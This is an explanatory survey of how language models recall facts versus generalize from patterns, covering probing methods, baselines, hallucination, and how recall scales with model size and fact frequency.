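# Factual recall and statistical generalization in generative models, and whether recall needs large scale

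## Facts, patterns and how a generative model learns both

A generative model is a computer model that produces new text, images or other data resembling its training data. A language model is a generative model that produces text. Given the words "Francesco Bartolomeo Conti was born in", a language model will normally continue with the name of a city, which it can produce in two ways. It may have stored the fact that Conti, a baroque composer, came from Florence. Or it may have stored nothing about Conti, and produce a city because cities usually follow "was born in", and an Italian city because the name looks Italian. Florence is a well-known Italian city, so the second way will sometimes give the right answer.

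Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, gave this sentence to BERT-large, a language model that Google had released the year before. The model assigned Rome and Florence a probability of about 17 percent each, followed by Naples (15 percent), Milan (9) and Bologna (8). Together, these five Italian cities received nearly two thirds of the probability. The list alone cannot show whether the network held any information about Conti himself, and neither can a score for correct answers.

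### How a language model turns text into predictions

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. How it processes them depends on its parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network. BERT-large has 340 million parameters, and the largest current models have hundreds of billions or more.

Most language models learn by next-token prediction. The probability of any text breaks up into a chain of smaller predictions, which for three tokens reads

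p(w₁, w₂, w₃) = p(w₁) × p(w₂ | w₁) × p(w₃ | w₁, w₂)

where the bar means "given". A network that can put a probability on every possible next token, whatever came before, can therefore put a probability on any text. It can also write: pick a token according to the probabilities, add it to the text, and repeat. BERT is a slight exception, since it fills in a hidden word from the words on both sides. When the gap comes at the end of the sentence, as it does for Conti, the two tasks are nearly the same.

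Training adjusts the network's parameters to make the training text as probable as possible. Multiplying millions of small probabilities is awkward, so one takes logarithms, which turn the product into a sum, and flips the sign (Heintz, 2026). The result is the cross-entropy loss. For a single token it equals −ln p, where p is the probability the network gave to the token that came next. If that token is Florence, the loss is about 1.8 when the network gave it a probability of 17 percent, and zero when the network gave it 100 percent. The training procedure, gradient descent, goes through the whole body of text, repeatedly shifting every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the average loss.

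The network itself is usually a transformer, which Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, call the standard architecture for large language models. Four of its parts matter for factual recall:

- The embedding turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers.
- Attention moves information between positions in the text. At each position it computes how much weight to give to the other positions it can see, and adds a weighted mixture of what it finds there.
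- The feed-forward layer, or MLP (multi-layer perceptron), works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a simple non-linear function, and multiplies by another matrix.
- The unembedding compares the final vector with one learned vector for each token in the vocabulary. This gives every token a score, and a function named softmax converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one.

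Attention and feed-forward layers alternate, and each adds its output to the vector already there. *How do language models learn facts?* (Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) summarises earlier work on how these layers recall a fact. For the Conti sentence, early attention layers would gather the pieces of the name at its last token. The feed-forward layers would then add what the network has stored about the man, much as a database returns the entry for a key. Later attention layers would pick out the birthplace, because the sentence is about where he was born, and carry it to the position where the model makes its prediction.

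Many image generators are diffusion models, which learn to estimate the random noise added to training images. To make a new image, these models start from pure noise and remove it gradually over many steps.

### What counts as recalling a fact

Factual recall means producing the specific answer tied to a subject when general patterns are not enough to work it out. Researchers often write such a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Conti, born in, Florence). Statistical generalization means producing new outputs that follow the regularities of the training data, whether or not they are true of the subject. Examples include writing a new sentence with correct grammar and naming a plausible Italian city as the birthplace of a composer about whom the network has stored nothing.

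Verbatim memorization is the reproduction of a particular training text or image. Zucchet and colleagues distinguish it from knowledge, which a model stores in a form that does not depend on the wording. A model that has stored only the exact sentence "Paris is the capital of France" has memorized the sentence but does not know the fact in this sense. To test for knowledge, they train models on invented biographies, in which birthplace is one of six attributes, and then test the models on each person using sentence patterns they never saw for that person, so that remembering a sentence does not help. They compare the score with a no-knowledge baseline, which is the best score a model could get if it knew how often each city occurs but nothing about individuals.

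With real training data, the distinction is less clear. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory about large language models, describes evidence that models can assemble a memory from several training passages that only partly overlap, which is neither copying one text nor knowing a fact apart from its wording. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) handles this middle ground with two criteria. A model "encodes" a fact if it can supply the answer when given the original Wikipedia passage up to the point where the answer appeared. It "knows" the fact only if it also answers four separate questions, two of which give the object and ask for the subject. For each task or question, more than half of the gradable responses must be correct. Many facts meet the first criterion but not the second, so researchers who report "recall" have to state which they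 measured.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, use "hallucination" to mean a plausible falsehood. They asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model with about 600 billion parameters, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January (the real date is in autumn). Each answer is a valid date in the requested format, so the model generalized correctly but failed to recall the fact. A lucky guess is easier to overlook than a wrong one, because if one of the three dates had been right, it would have looked like knowledge.

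### Why one training objective produces both

Ordinary training text doesn't mark which words are facts and which are patterns. Behnia, Deora and Thrampoulidis (2025) stress in *Facts in Stats* that a language model is trained only to predict the next token, without any labelled facts. It learns both to recall facts and to generalize from patterns because both abilities lower the same loss.

To use the token "Florence" again, with round numbers for illustration, a network that has learned only how often each city follows "was born in" might give it a probability of 1 percent, for a loss of 4.6. A network that also uses the Italian look of the name might reach BERT's 17 percent, for a loss of 1.8. To bring the loss close to zero, the network needs a link between Conti and Florence, which it can't infer from patterns in names or grammar. In gradient descent, all of these improvements count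 as reductions in the same total loss. The network tends to learn the general patterns first because they help with every biography in the data, while the link between Conti and Florence helps only with text about Conti.

*The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks* (Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová, 2026) makes this point more exact with a small mathematical model. A learner receives random inputs, each labeled +1 or −1. A fixed hidden rule decides most of the labels, and a coin toss decides the remaining fraction ε, which are the "facts". The learner isn't told which labels came from the coin toss, so it can't distinguish a fact from noise in the data. The rule and the facts are treated differently only in testing, when the rule is tested on new inputs and the facts on the old ones.

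Whether one learner can pass both tests depends on its spare capacity. When a tenth of the labels were random, a simple linear classifier could not do well on both at once, however Farné and colleagues set its regularization (a penalty that discourages large weights). A far more flexible learner, equivalent to a network of unlimited width, could fit the random labels almost perfectly and still apply the rule well to new inputs. Some flexible learners could not, because the result also depended on the type of non-linear function they used. These are stylised learners rather than language models, but they show that a single loss can be enough to learn both the facts and the rule, without labels marking which examples are facts.

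A low training loss does not guarantee that a model has learned any particular fact, because the loss is an average and a birthplace that appears once in a huge training set hardly changes it. Kalai and colleagues observe that any language model can be used to classify statements, by counting a statement as valid if the model gives it more than a certain probability. They prove that the model's error rate when generating text is at least about twice this classifier's error rate, minus some correction terms that are small in cases such as birthdays. A birthday that never appeared in training can't be inferred from a pattern, so the classifier must do badly and the model must produce errors. By a related argument, if 20 percent of the birthday facts in the training data occur exactly once, we should expect a model that has had only this kind of training to hallucinate on at least 20 percent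 of birthday facts.

The proof applies to models that fit the distribution of text well. A model that always answered "I don't know" or only repeated accurate training documents would make no errors, but it would be a poor model of language. So training a model to fit the distribution teaches it what a birthday looks like and also leads it to invent birthdays. Zucchet and colleagues found something similar with artificial biographies. Their models began giving confident wrong answers about unfamiliar people at the same time as they began giving correct answers about familiar ones.

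### Language models as knowledge bases

Petroni and colleagues were the first to test at length whether language models store facts as a by-product of training. They turned triples into sentences with a gap, such as "Dante was born in ___", and counted a fact as known if the model ranked the right word first. On 2,937 birthplaces, BERT-large scored 16.1 percent, compared with 4.6 percent for always naming the most common birthplaces. It scored 74.5 percent on relations that pair one subject with one object, such as capitals and countries. On birth dates it scored 1.4 percent, slightly worse than the 1.9 percent for naming common dates.

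The 16.1 percent birthplace result is better read as a mixture of recall and guesswork, in unknown proportions. It is well above what frequency alone would give, but that comparison doesn't account for clues in the name, and Petroni and colleagues themselves warned that BERT might have learned which words tend to occur together. Poerner and colleagues, in *E-BERT* (2019), showed that BERT predicts a person's native language from how the name sounds. This scores well because people with Italian-sounding names often do speak Italian. Cao and colleagues, in *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?* (2021), hid the person's name as well as the birthplace and found that, for most relations, the model's spread of answers stayed much the same. They described the original results as mainly "guided guessing".

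In *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters* (2020), Roberts and colleagues moved from gaps in sentences to ordinary questions. They further trained T5, another Google model, to answer trivia questions without consulting documents, a task now called closed-book question answering. Scores on the TriviaQA test rose steadily with model size, from 29.1 percent at 220 million parameters to 50.1 percent at 11 billion, which was early evidence that recall grows with size. Roberts and colleagues also noted that the training objective does not guarantee that a model will learn any given fact.

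### What "recall needs a large model" can mean

The statement that factual recall appears only at large scale can mean at least three things, and the evidence treats them very differently.

Small networks can store facts. One trained only on a list of composers and their birthplaces could learn where Conti was born, so it makes sense to study recall in a toy model. Behnia and colleagues trained a transformer with four layers and vectors of only 32 numbers, and it learned 100 arbitrary pairs of tokens perfectly while also learning the statistics of the filler text around them. Small networks also have room for many facts. Allen-Zhu and Li, in *Physics of Language Models* (2024), estimate that language models can store about 2 bits of factual knowledge per parameter, and *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) puts the range of published estimates at 2 to 4. Choosing one city out of 200 equally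 common ones takes 7.6 bits. At 2 bits per parameter, a network with a million parameters would have room for roughly 260,000 birthplaces, not counting the space needed to store the names.

A more plausible meaning is that small networks can store facts but do not when they train on ordinary text. The same small network would learn the list of composers if it saw nothing else, but fail to learn it if the list made up a small share of a large collection of web pages. Gu and colleagues report this pattern in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025), where they mixed invented biographies into other training text and tried models of increasing size. Accuracy on the biographies stayed near zero up to a certain size and then climbed quickly past 60 percent. When biographies made up a larger share of the mixture, the jump came at a smaller size. The threshold therefore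 depends on the training data as well as the size of the model.

The mildest version of the claim that recall needs large scale is that small networks trained on ordinary text store the most common facts and few others, so one might give Mozart's birthplace but miss Conti's. This version best fits the evidence from released models. In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) asked 38 models for scholarly references on 24 topics and checked whether the references were real. Accuracy rose with the number of parameters and the amount of published work on the topic, and in a set of 16 models these two factors accounted for 60 percent of the variation. This evidence is indirect, because the study tested references rather than facts such as birthplaces, and the amount of published work only approximates how often a topic occurs in training data.

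Calderon and colleagues report a compatible result for facts from Wikipedia. The smallest member of Google's Gemma 3 family, with 1 billion parameters, failed to encode 85 percent of the facts, compared with 23 percent for the 27-billion-parameter version. The small model still encoded roughly one fact in seven. The gap in encoding between popular and obscure facts was also much wider in small models than in the strongest ones. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro encoded 95 to 98 percent of the facts, but without intermediate reasoning they failed to recall between a quarter and a third of them.

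## How to tell recall from a plausible guess

A right answer, such as Florence for Conti, can come from a stored fact, but also from a clue in the name, a memorized sentence or a guess at a common answer. Researchers have ways to rule out each alternative, and a convincing claim of recall must address all three.

### Facts that no pattern can supply

The first step is to choose facts that a model can't work out from other things it has learned. Real birthplaces are a poor choice, because one person's may help predict another's. *Factual Probing Is [MASK]* (2021) questions whether even Dante's birthplace tells us nothing about John Donne's. It studies probes, which researchers train on some facts of one kind and then test on others. Training can pick up regularities that the facts share, and the score then reflects the probe's training as well as the language model's own knowledge.

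Invented facts avoid most of this problem. In an earlier part of *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li generated 100,000 fictional people and drew each person's birth city at random from a list of 200 US cities. A model can't infer from Anya Briar Forger's name, birth date or university that she was born in Princeton. Random strings of characters avoid the problem more fully because they contain no patterns.

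Artificial data can still include facts that follow from others. In the same dataset, a person's work city depends on their employer, so everyone at Meta works in Menlo Park. A model that has stored Forger's employer can supply her work city without storing it separately. Allen-Zhu and Li found that their models tended to link the city to the company rather than the person when the company came first in the text.

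### The no-knowledge baseline

Even when nothing hints at the answer, some guesses will be right, and the no-knowledge baseline allows for them. With 200 equally common birth cities, a guesser who knows nothing about individuals can do no better than give each city a probability of 1/200. This guesser is right 0.5 percent of the time and has a loss of

log₂ 200 ≈ 7.6 bits

(or 5.3 with natural logarithms). When some answers are more common than others, the baseline loss is the entropy of the answers,

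H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of people born in city i. Suppose that a fifth of the people come from one city and the other 199 cities share the rest equally. A model with no knowledge of individuals can now name the big city every time and score 20 percent. The entropy, however, falls only to 6.8 bits. The baseline for accuracy has risen fortyfold while the baseline for loss has dropped by about a tenth, so loss is the safer measure when a few answers dominate.

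Zucchet and colleagues rely mainly on loss. Each of their invented people has a birthplace and a current home (800 possible cities for each), one of 200 universities, one of 100 majors, one of 500 companies and one of about 74,000 birth dates. Averaging the logarithms of these six numbers gives a baseline of about 9.8 bits. A model with a lower loss must hold some information about individuals. The model's confident wrong answers about people absent from training pushed the loss above the baseline. Testing on such people also checks the data, because a loss below the baseline would mean the model can infer answers from something other than stored facts.

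The baseline also depends on how strict the marking is. Allen-Zhu and Li sometimes checked only the first token of an answer, which makes universities much easier to guess, presumably because many of their names begin with the same word.

| Attribute in Allen-Zhu and Li's data | Options | Best guess, whole answer | Best guess, first token only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birth city | 200 | 0.5% | 2.5% |
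| University | 300 | 0.3% | 37% |
| Major | 100 | 1% | 4% |
| Employer | 263 | 0.4% | 1.5% |
| Work city | set by employer | 13.7% | 14.8% |

A score of 35 percent on universities would be strong evidence of recall if the whole answer had to be correct, but no evidence if only the first token did.

For real facts, nobody can calculate the baseline exactly, because names and wordings carry unknown amounts of information. One alternative is to make the possible answers equally common. In the test set that Petroni and colleagues used, the most common answer to each kind of question covered 22 percent of cases on average. *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?* describes a replacement in which every answer to a given kind of question occurs equally often, so the most common one covers under 2 percent. BERT-large scored 30.4 percent on the original set and 16.5 percent on the replacement. On the replacement,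 its five most frequent answers still made up 52 percent of its predictions, although the five most common correct answers covered only 8 percent of cases.

The remaining 16.5 percent is still about ten times what a constant guess would score, so this result does not show that BERT had no factual recall. It does show how much a skewed test set can inflate a model's score. In one case on the original test set, BERT correctly named the city where a person worked 40 percent of the time when the sentence read "was born in", but only 11 percent of the time when it read "used to work in". The wrong verb happened to produce a mix of cities closer to the one in the test set.

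### New wordings and unseen questions

A model can beat the baseline by a wide margin just by reciting its training sentences, so Zucchet and colleagues held back some sentence patterns for each person. Each attribute had 25 patterns, of which they used 20 for training and 5 for testing, with a different split for each person. The model had therefore seen every test pattern in training, but only with other people, so an unfamiliar pattern can't explain a failure.

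Allen-Zhu and Li found that models can recite text they were trained on and still fail to answer most questions about it. They trained models on a single biography of each person, repeated hundreds of times, until the models predicted the first token of each attribute with over 99 percent accuracy. They then taught the models to answer questions about half of the people and tested them on the other half. The models answered fewer than 10 percent of those questions correctly, and did best on birth dates, which always came straight after the name in the biographies. When each person had five biographies with varied wording and order, the models answered 96.6 percent correctly.

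Test questions can also leak into the training data. In a test of recall, the fact has to have been in the training data but the question should not have been, or the model may be repeating an answer it saw next to that question. This is hard to guarantee for models trained on web text. Allen-Zhu and Li point out that deleting "Which city was Abraham Lincoln born in?" from the data may leave a question about where he grew up, or the same question in French. Their own design avoids the problem because the training data contains no questions about the tested half of the people.

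### Comparing a model with its training text

When training data is public, researchers can count how often it links a question to its answer. Wang, Antoniades and colleagues did this in *Generalization v.s. Memorization* (2024) for Pythia, a family of open models with 13 million to 12 billion parameters. Pythia was trained on the Pile, a public text collection of about 207 billion tokens.

Their measure starts from short runs of words, called n-grams, in the questions and answers. It pairs a run from the question with a run from the answer when a separate model rates their meanings as similar. For a question about the 1900 Olympics, one pair might be "1900 Olympics" and "Paris". Wang and colleagues then searched the Pile for documents containing both, and computed

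P(answer run | question run) = documents with both ÷ occurrences of the question run

They call this the task-gram probability. Across all pairs in a test set, they compared it with the probability that the language model gave to the answer run. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when the two probabilities rank the pairs in the same order and near 0 when the orders are unrelated. A high correlation, which they call distributional memorization, means that the model's confidence follows the counts in its training text.

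Wang and colleagues applied the measure to four tasks: translation, trivia questions (TriviaQA), exam questions in 57 subjects (MMLU) and school mathematics (GSM8K). Larger models did better on all four, but the correlation grew with size only on trivia, where it exceeded 0.35. On the MMLU questions that depend mostly on knowledge, it fell as the models grew. The study found no significant correlation for translation or mathematics, and the larger models' translations contained more phrase pairs that never occur together in the Pile. Larger size therefore brought a model's answers closer to its training text only on trivia, the task closest to pure factual recall.

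The result depends on the measure used. Wang and colleagues also tried the ∞-gram model, which predicts each token from the longest preceding stretch of text that occurs anywhere in the corpus. With it, the correlation fell as model size increased, even on trivia. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025) also calls its measure distributional memorization but uses the ∞-gram version, so its figures are not comparable with the task-gram ones.

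A correlation of 0.35 is also modest, and it describes a whole test set, so it can't show whether the model recalled any particular answer. A falling correlation doesn't have to mean less recall, either. Some facts appear in most documents that mention their subject, and others in very few. If a model learned both kinds equally well, its output would correlate less with the counts even though it recalled more. Wang and colleagues suggest something similar for MMLU, where the facts are rarer than in trivia.

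The researchers also confirmed that the Pile shared no runs of 8 or 14 words with the test questions, a check that catches copied questions but not reworded ones. Because a correlation doesn't establish a cause, they estimated how much individual training documents had lowered the model's loss on each test question. Documents with both halves of a pair helped more than documents with only the answer. This influence grew slightly with model size on trivia but shrank on translation and MMLU. These results support a causal reading, though the estimate used only 50 documents per question.

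### Recognizing a fact and producing it

People who can't think of a name can often pick it from a list, and language models can likewise recognize answers they can't produce. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) call this the generation-verification gap in *The Future of Facts*. They trained eight open models on 150 invented facts, each worded ten ways, such as the name of a drug that cures a made-up disease. After every pass through the data, they tested whether the model could produce the answer, and whether it could accept the right answer and reject a wrong one.

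The models learned to recognize the facts before they could produce them. More training usually closed the gap, although it persisted throughout in one of the smaller models. When Davidson and colleagues then trained the models on unrelated facts, the ability to produce the original answers collapsed, while recognition declined more slowly. When they replaced a fact with an updated version, the models produced the new answer but accepted both the old and the new one when asked to check them. A study that relied on yes-or-no questions could therefore count a fact as learned when the model can't produce it, or when the model also accepts an answer that contradicts it.

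Tests of recognition, in which a model judges whether a proposed answer is right, need their own baseline. If nine out of ten proposed answers are right, a model that always outputs "yes" scores 90 percent, so Davidson and colleagues subtract the score for always giving the more common verdict. The choice of wrong answers also matters, because "Banana" is easier to reject as the capital of France than "London".

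In a test of OpenAI's GPT 5.4 on basketball games from around 2013, the model produced the right score 50 percent of the time. When shown a score, it accepted 80 percent of the correct ones and rejected 88 percent of the false ones, an average of 84 percent. But random guessing would average 50 percent on that second task, while it would almost never produce the right score. If the model guesses at random whenever it doesn't recognize a score, 84 percent corresponds to recognizing 68 percent of them. Correcting for guessing therefore shrinks the gap between recognizing and producing scores from 34 points to 18. Some of the remaining gap may come from partial knowledge, because a rough memory of a game can be enough to reject a wrong score.

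Calderon and colleagues found a related gap when they reversed questions to ask for the subject. GPT-5 answered 83 percent of direct questions about facts it had encoded, but only 74 percent of reversed ones. With multiple-choice answers, reversed questions were no harder than direct ones for any of the 13 models tested, and for nine models they were easier. The models seem to have stored the link between subject and object in a form they can recognize in either direction, but they have more trouble producing the subject from the object.

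### Facts that are stored but hard to reach

A wrong answer is also ambiguous, since the model may never have stored the fact or may have stored it but failed to retrieve it. In *Rote Learning Considered Useful*, Wu, Das and colleagues (2025) deliberately produced the second case. They had a small open model memorize invented pairs of names joined by a meaningless token, with no indication of how the two people were related. The model gave the second name a high probability only when the input contained that exact token.

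Wu and colleagues then trained it briefly on 50 of the 100 pairs, using one ordinary question such as "Who is Gene Finley's mother?" For the 50 pairs left out, the average probability of the right answer to that question rose from 0.18 to 0.79. The model did not give the name in response to unrelated questions about the same people, so it had not just learned to output "Cody Ross" whenever "Gene Finley" appeared. The brief training can't have taught the model the pairs it left out, so it must have given the model a new way to reach them.

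For real facts, nobody can look up which ones a model has stored. Calderon and colleagues infer it from behaviour, using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and ten questions about each. Besides the passage-completion test for encoding, they ask ordinary questions with and without "thinking", meaning intermediate reasoning before the answer. This sorts facts into five profiles:

- Encoding failure: the model neither completes the passage nor answers the questions.
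- Direct recall: it has encoded the fact and answers without thinking.
- Recall with thinking: it has encoded the fact but needs to think before it can answer.
- Recall failure: it has encoded the fact but can't answer even with thinking.
- Inference without encoding: it can't complete the passage, but reaches the answer by thinking.

If a test consisted only of questions, the first and fourth profiles would look like the same error. The gap between encoding and direct recall is largest for obscure facts. Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model, had encoded 99.5 percent of the facts from popular Wikipedia pages and 94.5 percent of those from rarely visited ones. Of the facts it had encoded, it directly recalled 85 percent of the popular ones but only 63 percent of the obscure ones. Most of the obscure facts it seemed not to know were therefore encoded but not directly recalled.

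Passage completion may overstate how many facts a model has stored, because the passages run to about 100 words and a strong model can use that much context to narrow down an answer. Calderon and colleagues screened out answers that seemed guessable and did not allow thinking in this part of the test. But real passages provide no exact baseline for how often a model without the knowledge would answer correctly, so some of the 95 to 98 percent of facts that the best models "encoded" may be good guesses. Still, thinking recovered 40 to 65 percent of the encoded facts that reasoning models had missed, and at most about 20 percent of the facts they had not encoded. So large a difference would be surprising if passage completion measured only skill at guessing.

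Davidson and colleagues, by contrast, found that more reasoning effort barely changed how often models answered correctly. The two results are hard to compare because the studies tested different things. Calderon and colleagues compared thinking with no thinking and asked about encyclopedia facts, while Davidson and colleagues varied the amount of effort and asked about share prices, game scores and lottery numbers.

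Another way to look for inaccessible facts is to give the model a hint. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) started a model's reply with the first token of the correct answer and let the model finish. Across 16 open models, this corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors on English questions whose answers had at least two tokens. A random first token made the models' answers worse.

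A hint narrows the possible answers, so it can help a model guess correctly. Given that the host city of the 1900 Olympics begins with "P", a model may output Paris without having learned the fact. With 200 equally common cities, a hint that leaves five candidates raises the expected score from guessing from 0.5 to 20 percent. Sok and colleagues therefore paired questions with the same type of answer and swapped their hints. Each model had to continue both a right and a wrong start to the answer, to which it had assigned about equal probability beforehand. If hints only narrowed the options, the model's confidence should be the same after either start.

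In the four models tested this way, the right start led to the more confident continuation in 60 to 67 percent of cases, compared with 50 percent expected by chance. These were hard cases, in which the right start was not among the model's top candidates. The models contained some information about the right answer, but the margin over chance is small enough that guessing from the hint probably explains part of the improvement.

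In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) changed the model instead of the question. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries answers and training makes the correct ones more likely. They allowed no written reasoning and removed every test question about a fact that had come up in training. The score of Llama-3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, rose from 30 to 46 percent on Natural Questions, a standard question set. Either the model already held many of the answers, or it had learned to guess better.

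Comparing reinforcement learning with ordinary fine-tuning helps to separate recall from guessing, since both can teach a model what typical answers look like. On Natural Questions, fine-tuning brought no improvement, which suggests that the gain from reinforcement learning came from stored knowledge. On PopQA, fine-tuning raised the same model's score from 24 to 30 percent, close to the 31 percent reached with reinforcement learning, so better guessing may explain much of the gain there.

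Yang and colleagues also drew 128 answers to each test question before this training. Among questions the model had first answered wrongly, training fixed about 84 percent of those where the right answer had appeared at least 65 times. It also fixed 6 to 13 percent of those where the right answer had never appeared, so even 128 wrong answers do not prove that a fact is missing. One right answer does not prove that the model has stored the fact either, because 128 random guesses among 200 equally common cities would include the right one 47 percent of the time. Yang and colleagues treat the number of right answers as a measure of access only.

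## How recall changes with size in released language models

Larger language models recall more facts, and models of every size recall common facts more reliably than rare ones. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023) counted the training documents that mentioned both the subject of a trivia question and its answer. Models answered more accurately when there were more such documents. When the researchers removed some of these documents and retrained a model, it did worse on the affected questions, so the link was at least partly causal. Accuracy on rare facts also rose with model size, but so slowly that the researchers estimated models would have to grow by many orders of magnitude to answer such questions well.

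*When Not to Trust Language Models* (Mallen, Asai and colleagues, 2023) introduced the PopQA questions and measured each subject's popularity by its Wikipedia page views. Larger models did better mainly on popular subjects. On obscure ones, size helped little, and giving the model a relevant document to read helped much more.

Both results suggested that models have too little capacity to store rare facts. But Calderon and colleagues found that models fail to recall many facts they have encoded. The share of such facts rose with model size in the Gemma 3 family, peaking at 40 percent without thinking and 33 percent with it. Scores on ordinary questions therefore understate how much more the larger models store.

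### A formula for size and frequency

Smith and colleagues used their test of scholarly references to combine size and frequency in one formula. They asked each of the 38 models to list ten references on each of the 24 topics, and the models produced 8,913 in total. Some topics were broad, such as education, which has 5.9 million publications in the OpenAlex catalogue, and others were narrow, such as school dropout prevention in rural areas, which has 32. An automated service, SourceVerify, searched for each reference in scholarly catalogues and compared its title, authors, year, venue and identifier with the real record.

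A matching title or identifier counts for 0.25, matching authors for 0.20, and a matching year or venue for 0.15 each. A detail that contradicts the record counts for the same amount with a minus sign. The total is then divided by the weights of the details that the reference contains, and negative results become zero. For example, a reference with the right title, authors and venue, a wrong year and no identifier scores

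(0.25 + 0.20 + 0.15 − 0.15) ÷ 0.75 = 0.6

Another language model, Kimi K2, scored each reference 1, 0.5 or 0 for relevance to the topic. The quality of a reference is the product of the two scores.

The main analysis used 16 dense models, which apply all their parameters to every token, with between 1 billion and 405 billion parameters. The best fit was

quality = σ(1.48 log₁₀ P + 0.46 log₁₀ S − 5.19)

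where P is the number of parameters, S is the number of publications on the topic, and σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ) is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1.

Smith and colleagues do not state the unit of P, but only billions match their data. For an 8-billion-parameter model and a topic with 100,000 publications, the sum in brackets is

1.48 × 0.903 + 0.46 × 5 − 5.19 = −1.55

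which gives a quality of about 0.17. The two 8-billion-parameter models in the main analysis averaged 0.32 (Llama 3.1) and 0.05 (Qwen3) across all topics. If P were the full count of 8,000,000,000, the formula would give both models a nearly perfect score. At 405 billion parameters it gives 0.72, and the two models of that size averaged 0.64 and 0.70.

| Parameters | 1,000 publications | 100,000 publications | 10 million publications |
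|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 8 billion | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.35 |
| 70 billion | 0.25 | 0.46 | 0.68 |
| 405 billion | 0.51 | 0.72 | 0.87 |

These values, calculated from the formula, rise gradually. Quality reaches 0.5 at about 21 billion parameters for a topic with 10 million publications, 90 billion for one with 100,000 and 375 billion for one with 1,000.

In the formula, making a model ten times larger has the same effect as choosing a topic with about 1,650 times as many publications. Repetition may still matter a lot, because new publications on a topic mostly add new facts. A topic with a thousand times as many papers may have far less than a thousand times as many mentions of any one paper. In the fit, size alone accounts for 42 percent of the variation in quality, and the topic adds another 18 percent.

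The formula's shape comes from the idea of superposition, in which a network stores more items than it has dimensions by using overlapping directions that interfere slightly. More mentions of a fact strengthen its signal, and a larger network has less interference. A model recalls the fact when the signal stands out from the interference. If signal and interference both follow power laws, the logarithm of their ratio is a weighted sum of log P and log S, as in the formula. Smith and colleagues present this argument as a motivation for the formula, not a derivation. The S-shape fits their data only slightly better than a straight line, explaining 59.9 percent of the variation compared with 56.6 percent.

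### From invented references to obscure ones

The smallest models mostly filled in templates. They put common surnames in correctly formatted citations, which is statistical generalization without recall. Of the 215 references that Llama 3.2 1B produced, SourceVerify could verify only 22. Eight of its nine references on political science were to the same book, Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy* (1971), with different publication years. Qwen3 8B used 62 surnames for the first authors of 236 references, and "Smith" appeared in all 24 topics.

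Larger models produce more real references and fewer invented ones. SourceVerify fully verified 30 percent of the references from Llama 3.1 8B and found no support for 42 percent. At 70 billion parameters these figures were 63 and 18 percent, and at 405 billion they were 72 and 13 percent. The remaining references fell in between, often with some details of a real paper right and others wrong. These are hard to interpret because a partly correct reference can be a corrupted memory of a real paper or an invention that happens to resemble one.

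Larger models also recalled less famous papers. Among correct references, the median paper from Llama 3.1 8B had 2,419 citations, compared with 806 for the 405-billion-parameter version. Across ten models, the median citation count fell by slightly more than half with each tenfold increase in size. The true difference may be larger, because this analysis excluded about a tenth of the references, which had no confident match in OpenAlex and were probably more obscure than the rest.

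Even the largest open models may not have reached the ceiling on quality. DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open model with 1.6 trillion parameters, scored 0.85, above GPT-5, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, where quality seemed to level off between 0.76 and 0.81. The sizes of those three models are not public.

This model also did worse on rare topics, scoring 0.90 on climate change but 0.43 on school dropout prevention in rural areas. Smith and colleagues estimate that scoring 0.90 on the rarer topic would take about 50 trillion parameters, some 30 times as many as this model has. The rounded coefficients above give about 33 trillion. Both figures are far beyond the 405 billion parameters of the largest model in the fit, so they only roughly indicate how slowly recall of rare facts improves.

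### Objections to the reference study

Smith and colleagues compared existing models, so they could not vary size alone. Larger and newer models often have better training data too. Differences in training can outweigh size. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.32, while Gemma 3 27B scored 0.22. Within single families, where training methods are more alike, the fit accounted for 74 to 94 percent of the variation, but each family had only three to six models. The 384 combinations of model and topic in the main fit are not independent measurements, so the published margins of error are too narrow.

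Another weakness is that the number of publications only approximates how often the training text mentions a topic, and a topic with more publications has more papers to recall. Citation counts offer a partial check, because highly cited papers are probably mentioned more often, and the models recalled these papers first. Kandpal and colleagues' experiment, which removed documents from the training text, gives stronger evidence that frequency itself matters, though it tested trivia questions.

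Scholarly references are only one kind of fact, and all of these were in English. Each model also selected the ten papers it listed, so its score reflects the references it could produce most easily. A test that required particular papers would probably give lower scores.

Matthew Smith also has a conflict of interest, because he co-founded SourceVerify and would profit from its success. To limit this problem, the other four authors checked the service against human judgement. It agreed with human reviewers on 94.4 percent of ratings and never accepted an invented reference as real. All 17 disagreements were over real papers, cited with at least one wrong detail, that the service failed to confirm. Such mistakes make the scores slightly too low, but they are too few to explain a rise from 0.08 at 1 billion parameters to about 0.7 at 405 billion. The authors have released most of the data,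 so others can repeat the analysis.

### Other kinds of fact

In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) tested 31 models with up to 32 billion parameters on a wider range of facts. The models had to complete 2,146 sentences, such as "The capital of Hungary is", about capitals, official languages, athletes' sports, book authors, company headquarters and company founders.

In the Pythia family, accuracy rose from 13 percent at 160 million parameters to 53 percent at 12 billion. This comparison isolates the effect of size better than the reference study does, because every Pythia model trained on 300 billion tokens from the same collection, the Pile.

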